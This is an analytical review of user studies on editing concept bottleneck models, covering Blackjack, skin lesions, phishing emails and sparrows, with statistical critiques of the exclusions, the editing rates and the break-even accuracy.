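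Exploration is a simpler explanation. If a player wants to see what the model would suggest if the dealer held a ten, they enter a value they know to be false, and the test counts it as a failed correction. Most edits to the accurate Blackjack model were explorations, and that was the model whose accuracy fell. The paper combines the results for corrections and explorations, so it doesn't show how much this matters.

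The slider layout may have added to the problem. Each card value seems to have been a separate yes-or-no concept, so changing a total from 15 to 16 would take two edits. After only one edit, the model would receive two totals or none, which cannot happen in a real hand.

Some of the lost accuracy may also come from overwriting itself. Furby and colleagues did not measure this effect with a control like the one Skirzyński and colleagues used.

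The samples are too small to decide between these explanations. With about 32 edited images, the standard error of the clinicians' agreement rate is 8.5 points. Group averages in Blackjack mostly have standard errors of two to five points. Players with the accurate model averaged 84.6 percent without concepts and 91.0 percent with them, and even that difference would narrowly miss significance in a two-tailed test.

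### Criticisms of the design

Bogani and colleagues see some evidence in the Blackjack results that editing can help when a model is inaccurate, but they think that thirteen people per group is too few and that Blackjack isn't typical of the tasks people build CBMs for. They also object to using continuous sliders for concepts that are either true or false, such as whether the dealer's card is a ten, because a player can't know what 0.6 would mean.

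That objection is strong for playing cards, where there is nothing to be unsure about, but weaker for skin lesions, where a clinician may well want to enter "probably". However, someone who moves a slider to 0.6 might be expressing doubt or just trying out the model, and the study's records don't show which. A separate button for trying out changes would have solved this.

Bogani and colleagues add that the Blackjack study had no group that played without support. This overlooks the unaided first game, though that game is a poor substitute for such a group because each person played only one, always before any practice. Some of the rise from 74.4 to 83.6 percent could therefore be due to learning.

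A more serious gap in the expert study is that it had no comparison groups with less support. Every clinician had the model's diagnosis, its concepts and the sliders, so nobody can tell which of the three, if any, affected their decisions. The clinicians also worked without a patient history or several photographs of each lesion, which they might expect to have in practice. Bogani and colleagues included all the missing comparison groups in their own studies of 705 people, where editing was associated with better decisions about sparrows but not about phishing emails.

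## Two large randomised studies: phishing emails and sparrows

In each of the two studies by Bogani and colleagues, participants sorted ten items into two classes. The researchers randomly gave each person one of four levels of help:

- no support
- the model's predicted label
- the label and the model's six concepts, in boxes that were blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if it had not
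- the same label and boxes, but with boxes that the participant could click to change a concept and update the label

Each level adds one thing to the previous one, so comparing neighbouring groups shows what the label, the concepts and the editing each contribute. Everyone saw eight items that the model classified correctly and two that it got wrong, so always following the model would give a score of 80 percent.

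The participants were native English speakers from the UK. The researchers paid them £1.30 each and promised £5 more to the five most accurate. After exclusions, 363 people remained in the email study and 342 in the sparrow study, with 85 to 95 in each group.

### Two tasks with opposite difficulties

In the email study, people decided whether a message was legitimate or fraudulent. Most people do this regularly, but some of the concepts, such as "operational tone", are partly a matter of opinion. In the sparrow study, people had to tell Le Conte's sparrow from the Savannah sparrow. Few people know these species, but almost anyone can check a photograph for a striped chest. Bogani and colleagues thought a CBM might be more useful with the birds, because people would be less sure of the answer and better able to check the concepts.

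When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed on 90 percent of the sparrow labels but only 74 percent of the email labels. Participants gave the highest possible confidence rating to 12 percent of the sparrows and 25 percent of the emails.

The next table lists the concepts. The last column, calculated from figures in the paper's supplement, shows how often the model's concept matched the dataset's label on test items.

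| Name shown to participants | Label in the dataset | Points to | Model matches label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alert | fear or authority | fraudulent | 90% |
| Time pressure | urgency | fraudulent | 90% |
| Attachment interaction | open attachment | fraudulent | 94% |
| Update notification | curiosity | legitimate | 79% |
| Operational tone | neutral | legitimate | 90% |
| Reply request | reply | legitimate | 97% |
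| Warm-coloured eyebrow | buff nape | Le Conte's | 39% |
| Warm-coloured chest | buff breast | Le Conte's | 75% |
| Plain sides | solid belly | Le Conte's | 71% |
| Crested head | brown crown | Savannah | 49% |
| White throat | white throat | Savannah | 80% |
| Striped chest | striped breast | Savannah | 56% |

The averages are 90 percent for emails and 62 percent for sparrows, where guessing would give 50. The sparrow model was probably weak partly because the researchers left both species out of the concept predictor's training data, so it couldn't learn to recognise the species and fill in the concepts from that. The model still named the right species for 81.4 percent of the test birds by combining six weak signals.

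The new names were meant to be clearer, but some changed what the concept meant. The nape is the back of the neck, and a brown crown isn't a crest. A participant who correctly says there is no crest contradicts a model that learned to detect brown feathers.

The email labels have a different weakness. They come from *Constructing and Benchmarking* (Tóth, Bisztray and Dubniczky, 2025), which used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label a large collection of emails. On 100 emails that two experts had also labelled, the model's list of emotions matched theirs exactly only 25 percent of the time. The prompt also allowed at most three emotions and two intentions per email, so the labels can omit features that are present in the message.

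### How accurate the teams were

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none (p = .043 for the label alone, p < .001 for the label with concepts and p = .002 for the label with editable concepts). For sparrows, the label with concepts (p = .016) and the label with editable concepts (p = .005) were significantly better than no support, but the label alone was not (p = .512). The three kinds of support did not differ significantly from each other in either study. These p-values are corrected for multiple comparisons.

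Letting people edit the concepts therefore added at most about one point over just showing them. Seeing the concepts helped more, though part of that benefit may have come from the instructions. Before the task, people who would see concepts read a description of each one and the class it suggested, while the other sparrow groups saw only three example photographs of each species. Knowing that stripes suggest a Savannah sparrow would help someone even without a model, and no group received the descriptions alone.

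Concepts are also supposed to help people notice when the model is wrong, and for emails they did. On messages the model misclassified, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only the label (p = .047). Concepts showed no such benefit for sparrows. The averages imply that on misclassified birds, people were right about 69 percent of the time without support, 55 percent with the label, 50 percent with fixed concepts and 60 percent with editable concepts. None of these differences was significant.

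Teams that saw concepts scored two or three percentage points above the model's 80 percent, but Bogani and colleagues did not test whether their teams beat the model. They also chose the 80 percent themselves, and the email model was right 92.3 percent of the time on its full test set. Beating the model would be better than usual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments and found that combining people with AI tended to lower performance when the AI was the better of the two, as it was here. A newer analysis by the same group, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), puts teams 0.53 standard deviations above people working alone but 0.35 below whichever of the two did better alone.

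### The third who never edited

Of the participants who could edit concepts, 36 percent in the email study and 35 percent in the sparrow study never changed one. When Bogani and colleagues excluded these participants from the sparrow results, accuracy with editable concepts rose from 83 to 86 percent. Its advantage over label-only support, at 79 percent, then became significant, but barely (p = .049). Accuracy was still not significantly higher than with fixed concepts (p = .71).

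This comparison is unreliable because people chose whether to edit. Judging from the averages, the 30 people who never edited were right about 77 percent of the time. They saw the same information as the group with fixed concepts, which scored 82 percent, so they were probably less motivated or less good at the task. The label-only group presumably contained similar people, who stayed in the comparison. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain that dropping participants for what they did after random assignment makes the groups different again, which can cause an error of any size in either direction.

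Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote. They reply that self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the same exclusion in the email study brought no comparable improvement. Their supplement weakens this reply. It gives the odds of a correct answer with editable concepts relative to the odds with the label alone:

| | Everyone | Without the people who never edited | Increase |
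|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 1.15 | 1.41 | × 1.23 |
| Sparrows | 1.39 | 1.89 | × 1.36 |

The exclusion also improved the email result, by more than half as much as it improved the sparrow result. Editing an email's concepts made no measurable difference to accuracy, so the email improvement probably comes from which participants remained in the group. Much of the sparrow improvement could have the same cause.

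One method estimates the effect of editing on people who edit, without excluding anyone from the analysis. Mostazir, Buckman and colleagues (2026), in *Non-adherence in randomised controlled trials*, recommend it for medical trials in which some patients don't take the treatment. In its simplest form, the method divides the difference between the randomised groups by the share of people who used what they were offered. The groups to compare here are those with fixed and editable concepts, which differ only in the option to edit. For sparrows, the estimate is (83 − 82) / 0.65, or about 1.5 points, with a margin of error of roughly nine points either way. For emails, it is about zero. The method assumes that the option to edit has no effect on people who ignore it.

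The best evidence for editing comes from comparing items instead of people. Participants classified 88 percent of the sparrows correctly when they had changed at least one concept and 79 percent when they had not (p < .001). The difference remained among people who edited at least once, after accounting for each person's general accuracy and each picture's difficulty, so it can't be due only to better participants editing more. But people may edit when they happen to look closely, and someone who notices stripes that the model missed already has a good reason to answer "Savannah". For emails, the figures were 82 percent with edits and 83 percent without (p = .248).

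Bogani and colleagues attribute the rise from 83 to 86 percent mainly to people resisting the model's errors. Excluding the non-editors raised accuracy from 60 to 65 percent on misclassified birds and from 89 to 91 percent on correctly classified ones. But only two birds in ten were misclassified, so the first difference adds 1 point to overall accuracy and the second adds 1.6. The advantage over label-only support was also significant only where the model was right (p = .031). If editing helped, it seems to have helped people accept good advice at least as much as reject bad advice.

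### Why people leave the concepts alone

Non-use also occurs in other tasks. About half of the people who had sliders in the studies by Furby and colleagues never used them.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, where people only had to read the explanations. Participants predicted whether university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI suggestion, which usually came with an explanation. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87 percent of the people shown that explanation missed the instruction. In 44.8 percent of cases, people looked at the explanation for less than five seconds.

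The hidden instruction was on an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. In general, people spent a little over half as long on the second decision when the AI agreed with them. This suggests they look for reasons mainly when the answer surprises them. Doing so isn't necessarily careless, since accuracy rose from 65.5 percent before the suggestion to 72.3 percent after it, and people who decided quickly did no worse than those who took longer.

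The same reasoning applies to editing, because the £5 bonus depended only on the final classifications. A participant who agreed with the label gained nothing by fixing a concept. Some people may also dislike the controls. Participants in *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) used interactive explanations to explore how image models worked, but sometimes found the controls confusing or inconvenient. The paper recommends a good static display with optional interaction, but that design will leave many wrong concepts uncorrected.

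### Do people's edits repair more than they spoil?

Participants changed wrong concepts more often than right ones. For emails, they changed 22 percent of the concepts that differed from the ground-truth labels and 9 percent of those that matched. For sparrows, the rates were 33 and 5 percent. An oracle would change all of the concepts that differed and none of those that matched.

Whether such edits improve the concepts overall depends on how many were wrong to begin with. Bogani and colleagues don't calculate this, but it follows from their rates. Let m be the share of concepts that the model gets right, r the share of wrong concepts that people change and s the share of right concepts that they change. People then repair (1 − m) × r of all concepts and spoil m × s. They repair more than they spoil if

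m < r / (r + s).

The break-even point is 0.22 / 0.31 = 71 percent for emails and 0.33 / 0.38 = 87 percent for sparrows. If the model's concepts are already more accurate than that, editing makes them less accurate on balance. The next table applies the rates to the concept accuracies from the test sets.

| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even concept accuracy | 71% | 87% |
| Model's concept accuracy | 90% | 62% |
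| After edits at people's rates | 84% | 71% |
| After an oracle's edits | 100% | 100% |

On these figures, people's edits gain about a quarter of what an oracle would gain on the sparrows, and they damage the email concepts.

The items in the studies were not typical of the test sets, but the number of edits gives a rough estimate of the model's accuracy on them. Each participant saw 60 concepts and made on average 6.87 edits to emails or 9.62 to sparrows. Those totals fit the rates above if about 11 of the email concepts and 24 of the sparrow concepts were wrong, or accuracies of 81 and 61 percent. If the totals include repeated clicks on the same box, the true accuracies were somewhat higher. The researchers' own labelling also suggests a higher figure for sparrows, since they found no more than two wrong concepts on any bird that the model classified correctly. Even so, the model's accuracy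 was probably above the break-even point for emails and below it for sparrows.

The rates are less certain than they look, because not every edit was a correction. Participants were invited to explore how the label would change, as well as to fix concepts they disagreed with. A second click restored the model's value, but the concept still counted as changed. If people explored right and wrong concepts at the same rate, the calculated break-even point is too low. Suppose exploration accounts for five percentage points of each email rate. The break-even point would then be 0.17 / 0.21 = 81 percent, about the same as the estimated accuracy on the emails that people saw, and the edits would do no net harm.

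Also, some of the "spoiled" concepts in the email study were probably not spoiled. If two researchers disagree on a quarter of the labels, a participant who disagrees with the dataset may have read the message differently rather than made a mistake.

### What better concepts could have achieved

More accurate concepts help only if they change the label, and the two tasks differed in how often they could, apart from any difference in familiarity or fuzziness. The email model classified 93 percent of the test emails correctly with every concept set to the dataset's value, compared with 92.3 percent using its own estimates, so even a perfect user could hardly have improved it. Most of its mistakes must therefore come from emails whose six concepts point to the wrong class even when labelled correctly, such as a genuine reminder about an urgent deadline.

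For sparrows, correct concepts raised the model's accuracy from 81.4 to 100 percent. The perfect score again follows from CUB's class-level labels. The researchers chose six concepts that have opposite labels for the two species, so any one of them is enough to identify the species. Because all six predict the species equally well, training gives them weights of equal size. The label predictor then works like a vote in which each concept is weighted by the model's confidence in it.

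Concept values in this model run from −1 to 1, and a click replaces a value with 1 or −1, whichever has the opposite sign. Suppose a bird's six values give "Savannah" a total of −0.5, so the model predicts "Le Conte's", and the value for striped chest is −0.5. A click changes that value to 1, which raises the total to 1.0 and changes the prediction to "Savannah". Participants couldn't see how large the values were, so they couldn't tell which concepts the model had low confidence in. They also couldn't strengthen a weak detection they agreed with, which an oracle does whenever it replaces a correct estimate with 0 or 1.

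An oracle would have corrected both misclassified sparrows in each set of ten. Accuracy would therefore rise from 80 to 100 percent in the usual simulated test, while real teams with the same editable concepts reached 83. The study didn't measure the accuracy of the model's updated labels, so it's unclear how much of the shortfall came from people leaving errors in place and how much from people ignoring a corrected label.

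### Confidence and trust

Support made no significant difference to people's confidence in their answers about emails. For sparrows, people were more confident with editable concepts than without support (medians of 4 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 6, p = .025). No other pair of groups differed significantly.

Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly between the three supported groups in either study. After excluding people who never edited, Bogani and colleagues found a difference on one of eight questions, whether the system could do the task better than a novice. On a seven-point scale, people who edited gave median ratings of 3.5 for emails and 4 for sparrows, compared with 4 and 5 from people who saw only the label. Chance is a less likely explanation because the difference appeared on the same question in both studies, but editing may not have lowered the ratings, since people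 who doubt a model may be more inclined to edit it. The model was in fact more accurate than unaided novices, who were right on about 75 percent of the items compared with its 80 percent.

The researchers suspect that visible mistakes in the concepts make people reject correct labels. They tested this on sparrows that the model had classified correctly. Each wrong concept multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.72 when people couldn't edit the concepts and by 1.21 when they could. The two effects differed significantly (p = .042), but neither was significant by itself. It's plausible that people forgive a mistake more easily when they can correct it, but this evidence is weak.

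### When editing is likely to help

Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs are more likely to help under three conditions: people are unsure of the answer, the concepts are objective and easy to understand, and users are willing to interact with them. The studies can't establish the first two, though all three are sensible. They compare only two tasks, which also differed in how accurate the model's concepts were and in how much correct concepts could improve its labels. Either difference could explain why editing looked useful only for sparrows. A sparrow model with 90 percent concept accuracy would be a good test, because at the observed rates people would then spoil slightly more concepts than they repaired.

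Participants' own choices may have distorted the comparisons that support the third condition. A better test would randomly require some participants to review every concept before answering.

Attention checks caused a similar problem in the sparrow study. The researchers excluded 38 percent of the people they recruited, mostly for failing a check, and 130 of the 196 failures were in the group without support. They suggest that these participants weren't used to reading text on the screen and missed the instructions. To fill the groups, the researchers stopped assigning people purely at random after the first 400. The results were the same for those 400 alone, but that doesn't address the uneven exclusions. Because the checks removed more people from the unsupported group, those who remained may have been unusually attentive, so the studies may understate the benefit of support.

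Both tasks had only two classes. Bogani and colleagues expect that with more classes, people would be less sure of the answer and might need more help, but would also have more concepts to check. Six checkboxes are manageable, but the usual CUB model has 112 concepts.

The pictures were also easier to check than most, because the researchers kept only photographs that clearly showed every relevant part of the bird. They also confirmed the labels by hand. This was a fair way to test whether editing can work at all, but it removed the hidden chests and atypical birds that make corrections difficult. Participants could switch a concept on or off but could not answer "probably" or "I can't see it".

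Participants never learned whether their answers were right. This is realistic for many decisions, but it kept them from finding out how reliable the model was or whether their edits helped. Regular users who get feedback might learn which concepts to check, or they might learn that the label is usually right and stop checking.
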